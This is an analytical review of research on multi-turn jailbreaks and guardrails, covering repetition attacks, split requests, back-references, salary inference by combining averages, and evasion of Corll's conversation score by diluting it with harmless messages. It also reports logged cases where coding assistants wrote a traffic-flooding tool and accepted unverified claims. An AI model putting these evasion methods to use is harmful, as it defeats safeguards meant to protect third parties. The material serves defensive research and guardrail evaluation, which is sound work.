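Nguyen and colleagues tested repetition by itself by sending Llama 2 each of 50 harmful requests 100 times, without changing the wording. Chatbots normally choose words with some randomness, so the same request can get different replies. In the main experiment, the unaltered requests had a 0% success rate on this model. After 100 replies to each, a language model acting as judge found at least one harmful reply for 50% of the requests. With a keyword check, the figure was 100%, because the check counted any reply without a listed refusal phrase as a success,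 including incoherent or irrelevant text.

Repeating a request also gives a judge more chances to make a mistake. A judge that wrongly labels 1% of harmless replies as harmful has a 63% chance of doing so at least once in 100 harmless replies, if its errors are independent. Llama 2 is also a small model from 2023, so neither 50% nor 100% is a reasonable estimate for current models. Still, a single refusal is poor evidence that a model will refuse the same request again.

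*SEMA-Auto* (2026) points out that if any harmful reply within N turns counts as a success, the fair comparison is with a single-message attacker who gets N tries. A multi-turn method that does worse than that attacker has gained nothing from the conversation. The alternative is to count only the last reply, so that each attack has one chance.

Zhang and colleagues measured how much the number of tries affects an attack's success. They ran five automated multi-turn methods against four models, allowing up to 50 exchanges. They then repeated the test with at most ten exchanges, no fresh starts and no more than three retries per turn. The success rates of three methods fell sharply under the tighter limits, in one case from 81.1% to 45.9% against GPT-5. The rates of the other two changed by less than eight percentage points on every model, so those methods had not relied mainly on a large number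 of tries.

Success rates also fell under a stricter definition of success, which required three automated judges to agree. Under that definition, another method's success rate against GPT-5 dropped from 71.1% to 12.0%. With both fewer tries and the stricter definition, the five methods' success rates against GPT-5 ranged from 7.6% to 25.2%, compared with 24.1% to 81.1% originally.

The two methods that did best under these stricter conditions both write each message in response to the model's earlier replies, which Zhang and colleagues suggest may explain their advantage. If so, a conversation gives an attacker information as well as extra chances, because a partial answer or a hesitant refusal can indicate what to ask next.

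### The same request in one message or several

A more direct test keeps the content fixed and changes only the number of messages. For *Emerging Vulnerabilities in Frontier Models*, Gibbs, Kosak-Hine and colleagues (2024) built a dataset of attacks, each written both as one long message and as several shorter ones. Both versions disguise the harmful request with the same simple cipher. The researchers tested the attacks on eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, and labelled the results of 382 pairs by hand.

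On average, the attacks succeeded 21.0% of the time when sent in one message and 24.1% when spread over several. Some models showed larger differences. Of the attacks that worked on Claude 3 Opus, 41.7% worked only when spread over several messages and 8.3% only as a single message. On GPT-3.5, by contrast, a third of the successful attacks worked only as a single message, and none worked only when spread over several.

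Some attacks failed for reasons that had little to do with safety. GPT-3.5 understood 25.0% of the single-message attacks but only 16.7% of those split across several messages, so it may have produced fewer harmful replies partly because it lost track of the request. A more capable model might understand the same conversation and comply.

The sample is also small, at roughly 48 pairs per model. If the models' responses were randomly sampled, two runs of the same attack would sometimes have had different outcomes. Part of the difference between formats may therefore be chance. The study gives developers stronger reason to test both formats than to conclude that either is generally more dangerous.

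Other comparisons give conflicting results on whether extra turns help. *MultiBreak* (2026) gave single-message and multi-turn attacks one attempt each at the same harmful aims, and the multi-turn attacks exposed more weaknesses. This is evidence that their advantage doesn't come only from repeated tries. However, a program wrote the single-message attacks separately, so they may also have differed in quality. *M2S* (2025) condensed multi-turn attacks into single messages and found that they succeeded at least as often as the originals. For those attacks, the content apparently mattered more than its division into turns.

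*APort Vault* (Uchibeke, 2026) tests newer models with attacks that people wrote for money. In a public contest, participants tried to persuade an AI agent at a simulated bank to make payments that its policy did not allow. Uchibeke then replayed 4,371 of their attacks on 14 models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. Each attack ran once with only the last message and once with the full series of messages, although a few models did not complete all the multi-turn runs.

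The bank's records showed whether money had moved, so this test needed no judge to assess harmfulness. At the three levels where the policy allowed some recipients and forbade others, models without an outside check made a forbidden payment in 140 of 76,842 runs, or about 0.2%. Replaying the full conversation greatly helped one family of attacks but didn't help most others. At one level, 111 of the 113 forbidden payments in multi-turn runs came from one group of 103 attempts that used forged receipts.

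Success rates for payments may differ greatly from those for harmful text. The replayed messages also could not adapt to the new models' replies, so they lacked one of the main advantages of a live conversation. Uchibeke's company developed the payment safeguard that the study tests, but the comparison between one message and several does not depend on the safeguard. The results suggest that a few attacks that need the earlier messages can heavily affect an average for "multi-turn attacks".

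### What attackers do outside tests

In August 2026, Cisco's threat-intelligence group, Talos, published an analysis of prompts that real attackers had typed. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) reports that the attackers had accidentally exposed records of these prompts online. The records came from computers running AI programming tools such as Claude Code, Codex and Cursor.

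According to Cisco Talos' *Keep going bro, you've got this*, many attackers claimed to own the equipment they wanted to attack, or described their work as a security competition or a search for bugs that a company would pay them to report. Others used neutral words for harmful actions or saved instructions that told the model they had permission. Some split a risky task across several sessions and files. The attackers used no sophisticated encoding.

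One attacker asked for software that could flood a network with traffic, supposedly to test a home network. The model asked about the target and then wrote the software. It began to object after the attacker mentioned Android televisions and the number of connected devices grew, but by then it had supplied the basic tool. The model continued to object even though the attacker repeatedly said the devices were his own virtual machines.

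In another case, the operator of a bulk e-mail system wanted to send supposed account updates to people who might never have had an account. The model called this "phishing-adjacent". When the operator claimed that the recipients were former users of his site, the model accepted this without proof and withdrew its objection. It also invented an innocent explanation for file names that suggested the addresses came from other companies.

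These conversations resemble the multi-turn attacks that researchers test, especially those that use misleading context or split a task into parts. They also show a problem that single-conversation tests leave out. If an attacker asks for one component today and another in a new session tomorrow, even a guardrail that checks each conversation in full will be checking only part of the task at a time.

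Cisco Talos concludes that "guardrails did not provide much protection", but it also counts models' own refusals as guardrails, so the finding is not specific to static rules or other outside checks. Talos does not give a success rate. Its sample consists of people who carelessly left their records exposed, and more careful attackers may use other methods. Refusals also don't always end an attack. When one model refused, the attacker switched to a version without restrictions, which completed the task.

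## Why do fixed rules miss an attack spread over several messages?

A fixed rule that checks one message at a time gives the same result for the same message, whatever came before it. If every message in an attack is one that people also send for ordinary reasons, the rule can't block the attack without also blocking some of those people. Any per-message check has this problem, but static rules are weaker still because they match characters instead of meaning and stay the same while an attacker probes them.

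### The argument in symbols

Let x<sub>t</sub> be the text that a guardrail checks in turn t, either the user's message or the model's reply. A per-message check is a function f of this text alone:

f(x<sub>t</sub>) = 1 if the guardrail blocks the text, and 0 if it lets the text through

Whether a conversation is harmful can depend on everything in it so far, so harm is a function h of a longer input:

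h(x<sub>1</sub>, x<sub>2</sub>, …, x<sub>t</sub>) = 1 if the conversation is harmful, and 0 if it is not

Suppose that every message in a harmful conversation also occurs in some harmless one. To stop the harmful conversation, a guardrail that checks each message separately must flag at least one of its messages. Because the rules are fixed, the guardrail also flags that message in a harmless conversation and interrupts it. A per-message check that never interrupts a harmless conversation must therefore let the whole attack through.

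The argument holds whether f is a word list, a guard model or a person who reads each message without seeing the others. Making f random doesn't help either, because a guardrail that blocks x<sub>3</sub> half the time also blocks it half the time in harmless conversations.

The argument depends on every message having an innocent use. Many real attacks contain at least one message that hardly anyone would write for a good reason, and a per-message check can catch those attacks. A conversation-level check can also treat the same x<sub>3</sub> differently depending on the messages before it. But it can't distinguish good reasons from bad ones when people have the same entire conversation for both.

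### Two averages and one salary

Suppose the developer of the staff assistant lets it report average salaries for groups of employees. One employee wants to know what his colleague Daniel Reed earns. The design team has five members, and Reed is the only one who works outside Boston. The employee asks for the average salary in the design team, and the assistant replies that it is $60,000. He then asks for the average among the designers in Boston, which is $55,000. The rest is arithmetic:

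- Five designers earn 5 × $60,000 = $300,000 in total.
- The four in Boston earn 4 × $55,000 = $220,000 in total.
- Reed earns $300,000 − $220,000 = $80,000.

The assistant's output rule blocks a reply if an employee's name appears within 60 characters of a dollar amount. Neither reply contains a name, so both pass. The questions contain none of the words on the input list. Someone thinking of joining the design team might well ask the first question, and someone comparing pay between offices might ask both.

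Rounding the averages would give Reed little protection. If the assistant rounded them to the nearest $1,000, each could be off by up to $500, and the calculated salary by up to (5 + 4) × $500 = $4,500. In a team of 50, the error could reach $49,500, which would hide one person's salary fairly well. The danger therefore depends on group size, which an output rule that looks for names and dollar signs doesn't check.

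### The same problem in databases

Researchers studied this kind of inference decades before language-model chatbots appeared. Denning (1980), in *Secure Statistical Databases with Random Sample Queries*, gives almost the same example, in which the average salaries of two groups that differ by one person can reveal that person's salary. Dobkin, Jones and Lipton define the goal of protection as ensuring that no series of questions lets someone work out exact information about an individual, even if each answer is only a statistic.

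An obvious defence is to refuse questions about very small groups. *The Tracker* (Denning, Denning and Schwartz, 1979) shows how to get around this defence, using a fictional college with 12 people. The college's database answers only questions about groups of two to ten. Dodd is the only female professor of computer science, so the database refuses to give the total salary of "female computer science professors". But it reports that the college's five women earn $90,000 in total and that the four who are not computer science professors earn $75,000, so Dodd must earn $15,000.

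Raising the minimum group size is a poor remedy. If k is the smallest permitted group size and n is the number of people in the database, any group with between 2k and n − 2k members can be used to pad every forbidden question. Denning and colleagues call the formula that selects such a group a general tracker. They found that almost all databases have one and that it is usually easy to find. A rule strict enough to exclude general trackers would leave few useful statistics, and other methods could still expose individual records.

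Denning and Schlorer (1983), in *Inference Controls for Statistical Databases*, distinguish "memoryless" controls, which judge each question separately, from "audit-based" ones, which keep a record of earlier questions. Per-message and conversation-level checks differ in much the same way. One audit-based control refuses a question about a group that shares too many people with a group asked about earlier. This would stop the employee from working out Reed's salary, but once the assistant had reported the average for the whole company, it would also have to refuse the average for almost any department. Denning and Schlorer consider the control impractical for this reason.

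They also describe a more selective control, the "audit expert". It records which totals someone could calculate from the answers so far, and refuses a new question only if the answer would reveal one person's exact value. People wrote its rules by hand, so a rule-based system can catch the subtraction if it keeps a record of earlier questions. However, the audit expert does not prevent close estimates. Its task is also easier than a chat guardrail's, because a database can determine exactly which records each question covers. A guardrail for the staff assistant would first have to identify "the designers in Boston".

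### Which property causes which failure?

A static rule can miss a multi-turn attack for four different reasons. To separate them, we can change one property of the guardrail at a time and consider whether it would still miss the attack.

| What goes wrong | If the guardrail understood each message | If it used the whole conversation | If its rules changed during the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| The forbidden words never appear | It could catch the attack | Matching words would still fail | New words on the list could help |
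| A later message refers back to an earlier one | The reference would remain unclear | It could work out the reference | The reference would remain unclear |
| The output arrives in harmless pieces | Each piece would still look harmless | It could connect pieces in the same chat | Each piece would still look harmless |
| The attacker learns from each block | The attacker could still learn | It could limit the number of tries | Old lessons could stop working |

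Rules that match literal text can miss an attack that leaves out the words they look for. A guardrail that checks one message at a time can also miss references to earlier messages and requests split into harmless pieces. Attackers can learn what gets through mainly because the rules are fixed. Of these three weaknesses, only literal matching and fixed criteria are inherent to static rules, and most learned classifiers have fixed criteria too.

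### The forbidden words never appear

Rewording can get a single message past a word list, but a conversation gives the attacker more ways to avoid the listed words. If the employee and the assistant agree in the first turn to call Reed's salary "the blue number", the later question "What is the blue number?" contains no suspicious word. To catch that question, a guardrail would need the earlier turn and a way to work out from it what "the blue number" means.

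Dhahbi and Thimmaraju (2026), in *Stop Testing Attacks, Start Diagnosing Defenses*, provide some indirect evidence about the difference between words and meaning. They tested GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro with 3,312 single prompts. Some disguised the wording of a harmful request, and others disguised its purpose. They scored each reply from 0% for a complete refusal to 100% for full compliance. Direct requests averaged 7% to 21%, depending on the model. Disguising the wording raised this only to 8% to 22%, while disguising the purpose raised it to 45% to 72%.

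The models apparently recognised many requests whose disguised wording could have defeated a list of exact words. Dhahbi and Thimmaraju sorted prompts by the kind of check they were meant to evade, literal or intent-based, but tested whole models rather than each kind of check separately, so the study doesn't measure how well a word list would have done. They also describe their division of a model's defences into checkpoints as an abstraction. The results are consistent with purpose being harder to judge than wording, but they cannot show what share of failures comes from literal rules.

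### A later message refers back

People rarely repeat the full context in each message. Suppose the employee asks who works in accounts, and the assistant lists several people, with Maria Lopez second. He then asks about the usual pay range for accountants, which the assistant is allowed to disclose. When he follows with "And for the second person on your list?", the assistant gives Lopez's pay, "$84,000".

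The third message contains no forbidden word and no name. The same message could follow a question about office hours, and the answer would then be harmless. Even a perfect classifier wouldn't help if it checked each message separately, because the missing information is in the earlier turns. The output rule also fails because the reply contains an amount but no name.

An attacker doesn't need to plan such references, because they are a normal part of conversation. Dhahbi and Thimmaraju mention Crescendo, an attack that begins with harmless questions and gradually escalates. The title of the paper that introduced it, "Great, now write an article about that", is a typical back-reference. Whether a per-message guardrail should block this sentence depends on what "that" refers to. Researchers do not appear to have measured how often such references are the only reason an attack gets past a guardrail,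 so it's hard to say how much this cause matters compared with the others.

Giving a literal rule the whole conversation would solve only part of the problem. The output rule could then check text containing both Lopez's name and the amount, but the messages between them would probably put them farther apart than the rule's 60-character limit. If the developer removed the limit, the rule would block any conversation that mentioned an employee and later a price. The guardrail needs both the earlier text and some way to determine what the reference means.

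### The output arrives in harmless pieces

In the Reed salary example, each reply is an accurate, unambiguous statistic. Even a careful human reviewer who saw only one of the averages would probably approve it, because the harm comes from combining the two.

A conversation-level check can prevent this only if both requests are in the same conversation. To catch an employee who asked for the second average in a new chat, the guardrail would need a record of everything he had asked. Two employees could also ask one question each and compare answers. To catch them, the guardrail would have to treat any two employees as possible partners, so it might refuse someone because of a stranger's earlier question.

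### The attacker learns from each block

An attacker can learn how to get past a fixed rule by trial and error, because the rule treats the same message the same way every time. If the assistant blocks "Where can I find the disciplinary policy?", the employee can remove one word at a time until the message passes, and so learn which word caused the block. The wording that passed will keep working for him and anyone he shares it with until someone edits the rule. A frozen learned classifier has the same weakness, although the attacker may need more tries if the score depends on many words.

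Random decisions would be a poor solution. If a guardrail randomly blocked a message half the time, an attacker who sent it ten times would get it through at least once about 99.9% of the time. Denning points out a similar problem with adding fresh random noise to statistics, because someone can repeat the question and average the answers. Giving the same result every time offers some protection in both cases.

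Limiting the number of tries is more promising. A rule that ended the chat after three blocked messages would give the employee fewer failed attempts to learn from. The limit could be a fixed number, but the guardrail would have to remember earlier turns to apply it. Part of this weakness therefore comes from checking each message separately.

Wu, Wang and Liao (2025) argue in *Active Honeypot Guardrail System* that attackers adjust to each refusal, while static lists and thresholds either miss gradual attacks or block too many ordinary users. They propose asking suspicious users follow-up questions that encourage them to reveal their aims. Their argument has little evidence behind it so far. They report no large-scale measurements, and their test set contains no harmless conversations, so it cannot show how many ordinary users their system would wrongly block.

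Even a guardrail that tracks the whole conversation can leak protected information if an attacker can work out why it refused. Suppose the assistant tells an employee that the highest salary among Ana, Ben and Carla is $95,000, and the employee then asks for the highest salary among Ana and Ben. If the answer is also $95,000, the assistant can give it without revealing anyone's exact salary. If it is lower, the answer would show that Carla earns $95,000. A guardrail that refused only in the second case would reveal Carla's salary by refusing. *Statistical Database Auditing Without Query Denial Threat* addresses this problem with a control whose refusals do not disclose data.

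### What no filter can guarantee

*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) examines the limits of filters in general. It defines a filter as a function that takes one string of text and returns it unchanged if it belongs to a set P of permissible strings. Otherwise, the filter returns a permissible replacement, such as a refusal. A filter is syntactic if P depends on the form of the text, such as the absence of certain words, and semantic if P depends on its meaning. Pattern rules are syntactic, while guard models are an attempt at semantic filtering.

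The undecidability argument by Glukhov and colleagues concerns programs, which language models can write. Suppose a filter has to block every program that would e-mail a company's salary file to an outsider. A program might run a harmless calculation and e-mail the file when the calculation ends, so it is dangerous only if the calculation ends. A filter that judged every such program correctly could determine whether any given calculation ends, and computer scientists have proved that no algorithm can do this in all cases. Rice's theorem, which the argument relies on, extends this result to every property of a program's input-output behaviour that some programs have and others lack.

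The proof assumes computers with unlimited memory and a filter that must never make a mistake. The theorem therefore does not strictly apply to real computers, which have limited memory, as noted in the paper. It also gives no error rate, so a filter could still be right about nearly every program that people write. But the result applies to any algorithm, so training a better classifier cannot produce one that is right about every possible program.

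A second argument, which covers text of limited length, assumes that the model can translate its reply into any reversible code the user describes and that the filter doesn't know the code. "The canteen opens at nine" could then be a fact about the canteen or an agreed code for "Reed earns $80,000". Since some code could turn any forbidden reply into any permitted one, a filter that has to be certain must either block or allow every reply. This result applies only to filters that check outputs alone, because a filter that also read the user's instructions might learn the code. Real models also don't always follow such instructions correctly.

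The "mosaic prompt" argument is the most relevant to multi-turn attacks. Glukhov and colleagues write a forbidden text w as

w = S(e<sub>1</sub>, e<sub>2</sub>, …, e<sub>n</sub>)

where each e is a permitted piece and S is the way to put the pieces together. For Reed's salary, the pieces are the two averages and S is the multiplication and subtraction. Their own example is malicious software made of functions that each have ordinary uses. If the user requests each piece in a separate conversation, the filter can confirm that every piece is permissible but cannot detect what they become together.

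This works only if the user knows S and which pieces to request, which can be a lot to know. For example, every forbidden text consists of permitted letters, but someone who knows which letters to request, and in what order, already knows the text. The argument proves only that approving each piece does not guarantee a safe whole. For a given harmful task, a useful set of pieces may not exist, or an attacker may not be able to find it.

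Even if the staff assistant could say only "yes" or "no", an employee could work out Reed's salary by asking whether Reed earns at least $64,000 and then halving the remaining range with each question. Seven answers would distinguish 2<sup>7</sup> = 128 possible salaries, one for each whole thousand from $0 to $127,000. No output rule could prevent this without banning one of the two words, though an input rule could block the questions.

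These arguments apply to learned filters as much as written ones, because they treat a filter as a function, however it was built. One advantage of rules is that a computer can always determine whether a text contains a given pattern. But Glukhov and colleagues note that a text can pass every such test and still be harmful. The safest syntactic filter would allow only replies that people had approved in advance, and they would also have to check combinations of replies. With 100 approved replies, a five-turn conversation could have 100<sup>5</sup>, or ten billion, different sequences of replies.

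### Lower risk instead of a guarantee

A guardrail can be worth having even if it sometimes fails. Antivirus programs stop many malicious programs, though they cannot recognise every one. *Position* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2024), a later version of their paper, accepts part of this objection. It acknowledges that the research studied worst cases, that attackers may not be able to find the undecidable ones reliably, and that demanding certainty may be too cautious. It maintains that codes and mosaic prompts are more serious practical threats than undecidability because attackers could use them reliably.

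Under the formal argument about f, blocking an ambiguous message inconveniences some legitimate users, but that may be acceptable. Suppose employees ask about the designers in Boston in 40 conversations a year, and in ten of these they are trying to work out Reed's salary. Blocking the question would prevent ten disclosures and inconvenience 30 people with legitimate reasons. A company that treats pay as strictly confidential might accept this, but a public agency required to publish salary statistics probably would not.

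Splitting a request can work against the attacker. If a guardrail had an independent 10% chance of flagging each of five necessary pieces, all five would pass only 0.9<sup>5</sup>, or about 59%, of the time. However, false alarms add up in the same way. With a 5% false positive rate per message, the guardrail would interrupt about 23% of harmless five-message conversations. The 59% figure also applies only if the attacker gives up after one block. With a static rule, he can reword the blocked piece until it passes and then reuse that wording.

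Database research moved in a similar direction. By 1983, after years of mostly negative results, Denning and Schlorer had concluded that simple limits combined with small distortions of the statistics could be secure enough for many purposes. One such distortion is Denning's proposal to calculate each answer from a random sample of the group. If the system includes each person with probability p, the typical relative error in a reported group size is

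√((1 − p) / (np))

where n is the true size of the group. With p = 0.5, the error is about 10% for a group of 100 and 33% for a group of nine. Statistics about large groups remain useful, but an employee can no longer be sure that two groups differ by exactly one person. To prevent him from averaging away the error, the system should use the same sample whenever someone repeats a question.

*Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (2024) applies related ideas to language models. It limits how much forbidden information answers may reveal, rather than judging whether each answer is permissible, and uses a randomized mechanism to stay within that limit. This trades some usefulness for safety, much as larger errors make salary statistics safer but less informative.

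For high-risk uses, Glukhov and colleagues recommend borrowing methods from computer security, such as access controls. The staff assistant's developer could give it access only to the salary of the employee who is asking, and to no averages. The assistant then could not reveal Reed's salary from company records, however the employee divided up his questions. This protection is harder to apply to dangerous knowledge that a model learned in training, because that knowledge isn't stored in a separate file that a developer can block.

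## Can rules be made to keep track of a conversation?

A hand-written rule can take earlier messages into account if the guardrail keeps a record of them. The guardrail can give each message a suspicion score and combine the scores, or it can count how often a user triggers a rule and end the chat when the count reaches a fixed limit. Both methods depend on rules that check individual messages, so they help against an attacker who repeatedly sends slightly suspicious messages, but not against one whose messages each look harmless to the rules.

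### A score for the whole conversation

Corll's *Peak + Accumulation* gives a complete formula for combining message scores. Each message first gets the sum of the weights of the categories it matches, such as 0.5 for telling the model to take on a different role. The guardrail then calculates

conversation score = min(1, P + 0.45 × M + 0.15 × (C − 1) + E + R)

where

- P is the highest score of any message,
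- M is the share of messages that match at least one category,
- C is the number of different categories matched so far (if C is 0, the guardrail leaves this term out),
- E is 0.2 if the scores have risen with every message over at least the last three, and otherwise 0,
- R is 0.7 if the user keeps sending nearly the same message, and otherwise 0.

The guardrail blocks the request if the result is at least 0.7. It scores the user's messages and tool outputs, but not the model's replies.

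Suppose an employee sends the staff assistant four messages, each saying that it is now the payroll system, and each message scores 0.5. No message reaches 0.7, but the conversation scores 0.5 + 0.45 = 0.95. The table compares this with Corll's two other examples.

| Message scores | Highest score | Share of matches × 0.45 | Variety | Total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0, 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.1125 | 0 | 0.4125 | Allowed |
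| 0, 0.3, 0, 0.5 (two categories) | 0.5 | 0.225 | 0.15 | 0.875 | Blocked |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 (one category) | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0 | 0.95 | Blocked |

The repetition bonus, R, is based on research suggesting that many multi-turn attacks amount to repeated tries. The guardrail splits each message into overlapping three-word sequences, then divides the number of sequences two neighbouring messages share by the number of different sequences in the two combined. If the result is above 0.5 for three pairs in a row, the guardrail adds 0.7, which is enough to reach the threshold without any suspicious phrase. An employee who pasted the same draft letter four times to ask for small corrections could therefore be blocked. But the guardrail skips messages of fewer than 20 tokens, so someone could ask "What does Maria Lopez earn?" fifty times without triggering the bonus.

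### Why an average doesn't work, and what the proof leaves out

A more obvious method is to average the message scores, perhaps giving later messages more weight. Corll proves that this cannot reveal a persistent attack made of moderately suspicious messages, at least with a threshold above their individual scores. Let s<sub>i</sub> be the score of message i and w<sub>i</sub> its positive weight. If every message has the same score s, the average is

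(w<sub>1</sub>s + w<sub>2</sub>s + … + w<sub>n</sub>s) / (w<sub>1</sub> + w<sub>2</sub> + … + w<sub>n</sub>) = s

A weighted average of message scores never exceeds the highest score, so a guardrail that averages will never block a conversation whose messages would all pass a per-message check with the same threshold. For example, four messages that each score 0.5 average 0.5, whatever the weights, so a guardrail with a threshold of 0.7 lets the conversation continue. Corll tried averaging on nine attacks he wrote himself, and five of them scored between 0.3 and 0.5.

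A developer could respond by lowering the threshold, which can separate a conversation full of suspicious messages from an otherwise clean one with a single suspicious message. Corll mistakenly suggests that this would not help because the two would score the same. His weights rise evenly from 1 for the first message to 2 for the last, so four scores of 0.5 average 0.5, while scores of 0, 0, 0 and 0.5 average about 0.17, and a threshold of 0.4 would separate them. Corll applies a threshold of 0.7 to both formulas, but a fair comparison would give each the threshold that suits it best.

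His own score doesn't grow with the length of an attack either. M is the share of messages that match, so four out of four and twenty out of twenty both give 0.95. Its main advantage over an average is that harmless messages can't lower the highest score, although they still lower M.

An attacker can exploit this dilution. Suppose the employee first asks six harmless questions and then tells the assistant, in four differently worded messages, that it is the payroll system. The score after the tenth message is 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.45 = 0.68, and the guardrail allows all ten. Without the six harmless questions, it would have blocked him at the second message. For a category with a weight of 0.3, such as claims of special permission, at least 89% of the messages must match for M to raise the score to 0.7.

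Short conversations have the opposite problem. Suppose an employee asks about office hours and then writes "You are now in character as my manager" to practise asking for a raise. If the phrase matches, the score is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.45 = 0.725, and the guardrail blocks a harmless request. One more harmless question beforehand would have lowered the score to 0.65. Similar role-play phrases caused some of the false alarms in Corll's test. The 10,000 real conversations in that test all had at least three user messages, so its false positive rate may not apply to shorter ones.

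### How well the score did in Corll's test

Corll tested the formula on 588 attack conversations and 10,066 harmless ones. The guardrail flagged 534 of the attacks, a recall of 90.8%, and 121 of the harmless conversations, a false positive rate of 1.20%. Its precision was 81.5% on this test set, where about one conversation in 18 was an attack. If only one in 1,000 were an attack, the same recall and false positive rate would give a precision of about 7%.

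Corll also tried two other collections of attacks, and the guardrail caught none of them. The attacks in SafeMTData gradually escalate from harmless questions, and those in Anthropic's hh-rlhf use social manipulation. Corll excluded both from his results as out of scope because they contain none of the phrases his patterns match. He says detecting them requires a language model that can judge meaning.

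Limiting a tool to prompt injection is reasonable, but the limit matters more than the headline figures suggest. Corll cites Crescendo, the best-known gradual attack, as a reason conversation-level checks are necessary, and says that his escalation bonus captures its pattern. But the bonus applies only if message scores rise. In a gradual attack made of ordinary questions, every message scores zero, so the bonus never applies.

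Corll's method of building the attack conversations also favours the rules. He could find no public collection of multi-turn prompt injections, so he started with about 82,000 single-message attacks from the WildJailbreak dataset. From these he took 5,529 sentences that fell into four of his guardrail's categories and combined them into 579 conversations. Of these, 179 repeat one category, 300 mix several, and 100 begin harmlessly and then escalate. He also added nine attacks of his own. The test left out sentences that fit none of the categories, although an attacker could use them.

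The 90.8% therefore mainly measures how well the formula adds up signs that the attacks were chosen to contain. It is not an estimate of how many real multi-turn attacks the guardrail would catch. If a share q of real attacks contained no listed phrase and the guardrail caught the rest as often as in the test, its recall would be

0.908 × (1 − q)

If q is one half, that is about 45%. Nobody can estimate q from Corll's data, because he fixed it at zero when he assembled the conversations.

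Measured recall also depends on the mix of attack types in the test. Corll varied the number by which the formula multiplies M. When he raised it from 0.375 to 0.400, recall rose from 77.4% to 89.8%, a difference of about 73 conversations. This happened because conversations in which every message matches one category with a weight of 0.3 score 0.675 at the lower setting and 0.700 at the higher one, so they all cross the threshold together. A test with more or fewer of these conversations would have given a different recall for the same guardrail.

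Even the labels partly follow the formula's logic. Corll included 60 conversations with one attack phrase among several harmless messages, labelled them harmless, and counted the guardrail as correct for allowing all of them. That is the right result if the phrase was innocent, but an attacker may need only one message to work.

Corll says he chose the settings using different conversations from those in the final test. But the chart of his search for the best setting lists the same totals as that test, 588 and 10,066, and the results at the chosen setting are identical to the final ones, which casts some doubt on the separation. Corll is the preprint's only author and also develops Parapet, the firewall that uses the score. Parapet's website, *Open-source LLM security*, repeats the recall and false positive rate but doesn't mention the two collections on which recall was zero.

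### Ending a session after several flags

A simpler rule counts how many messages the guardrail has flagged and closes the session when the count reaches a limit. According to *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik, 2026), services already close sessions after repeated violations. The best evidence on how well this works comes from Gandalf, an online game by the AI security company Lakera. Players try to make a chatbot reveal a password, so no judge has to decide whether an attack succeeded.

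Pfister, Volhejn and colleagues (2025), in *Gandalf the Red*, analysed 279,675 prompts that 15,448 players sent in 36,286 sessions during October and November 2024. A session consists of one player's attempts at one level of the game. The researchers randomly assigned each player one of three OpenAI models and one of three kinds of chatbot. They also varied the order of three defences:

- a word check that, in the general chatbot, blocks messages containing "password" or "secret" and replies containing the password itself
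- a language model that judges each message together with the reply
- longer instructions in the system prompt, which are not a guardrail in the sense used here because they work inside the model's input

The study measures security by the attacker failure rate, the share of attackers' sessions that end without a success. It measures disruption to ordinary users by the session completion rate, the share of harmless sessions that the defence never blocks. In single-message sessions, the attacker failure rate is 1 minus the attack success rate. In longer sessions, it accounts for an attacker's ability to try again after failing.

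In the general chatbot, players failed to get past the word check in 43% to 66% of sessions, depending on the model. They could get around it by, for example, asking for the password backwards. Those who succeeded sent 16 to 22 prompts on average, which suggests why counting flags can help, since someone who needs that many attempts will probably set off a rule before one works.

Pfister and colleagues tested this on the hardest cases, in which a player obtained the password with a final prompt that none of the three defences blocked. They ran every prompt from these sessions through the defences again and counted the flags. Ending each session at the combined defence's third flag would have stopped 75% of these attacks.

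The players did not know about any limit, however. An attacker who expects the session to end after three flags may choose his words more carefully or test them somewhere else first. He may also open a new session, unless the guardrail counts flags for each account. The researchers counted only each player's first session at a level. The real benefit of a limit could therefore be smaller than 75%.

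### What the limit costs ordinary users

Pfister and colleagues had no multi-message conversations from harmless users, so they simulated them. They assumed that a guardrail wrongly flags each harmless message with probability p, independently of the others. A session of L messages then stays below a limit of T flags with probability

Σ<sub>k=0</sub><sup>T−1</sup> (L choose k) p<sup>k</sup> (1 − p)<sup>L−k</sup>

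where "L choose k" is the number of ways to pick k messages out of L. They averaged this over the lengths of the attackers' sessions.

The cost depends heavily on what people talk about. With GPT-4, the combined defence wrongly flagged 1.9% of ordinary chatbot prompts. On 60 harmless prompts that the researchers wrote to resemble attacks, such as questions about keeping passwords safe, the rate was 26.3%. For a session of ten messages, the formula gives these shares of harmless sessions that the guardrail would end:

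| The session ends at | Ordinary prompts | Prompts that resemble attacks |
|---|---|---|
| The first flag | 17.5% | 95.3% |
| The second flag | 1.5% | 78.4% |
| The third flag | 0.07% | 51.3% |

Waiting for a third flag makes wrongly ended sessions very rare for ordinary prompts. It would still wrongly end about half of the ten-message sessions at a help desk that answers questions about passwords all day. The result for ordinary prompts is probably too favourable, because it assumes that messages are flagged independently, and someone who asks one question about passwords is likely to ask another.

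A count also becomes stricter as a conversation gets longer. With ordinary prompts and a limit of three flags, the guardrail ends 0.07% of harmless sessions with ten messages and 1.9% of those with thirty. Corll's score avoids this by using the share of suspicious messages, but an attacker can lower that share by adding harmless ones. A developer could count only the flags in the last ten or twenty messages, which would let an attacker wait until old flags expire.

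To choose a limit, Pfister and colleagues combine the two rates into one number:

value of a defence = (1 − λ) × attacker failure rate + λ × session completion rate

Here λ is the weight, between 0 and 1, that the developer gives to ordinary users compared with security. With λ = 0.4 and prompts that resemble attacks, a limit of two flags gave the formula its highest value. The formula makes the trade-off explicit, but the developer still has to choose λ, and a bank and a recipe website would reasonably choose different values.

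### Combining defences and narrowing the task

A session limit can work only as well as the checks that supply its flags. Pfister and colleagues took the last prompt of each session, left out those that a short instruction in the system prompt stopped, and sent the rest to all three defences. Only 14.5% of the attacks failed against every defence. The defences often caught different attacks, so a system that uses all three can catch more than any one of them.

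The trade-off between security and usability depends on how a developer combines the three defences. Blocking a message if any defence flagged it stopped 87% of these attacks but let through only 62% of the harmless prompts that resemble attacks. Requiring all three to agree let through 99% of the harmless prompts but stopped only about 15% of the attacks. When security and usability had equal weight, the best combination scored 0.79, compared with 0.75 for blocking on any flag and 0.57 for requiring agreement. When usability had three times the weight of security, the best combination ignored a flag that came from the word check alone.

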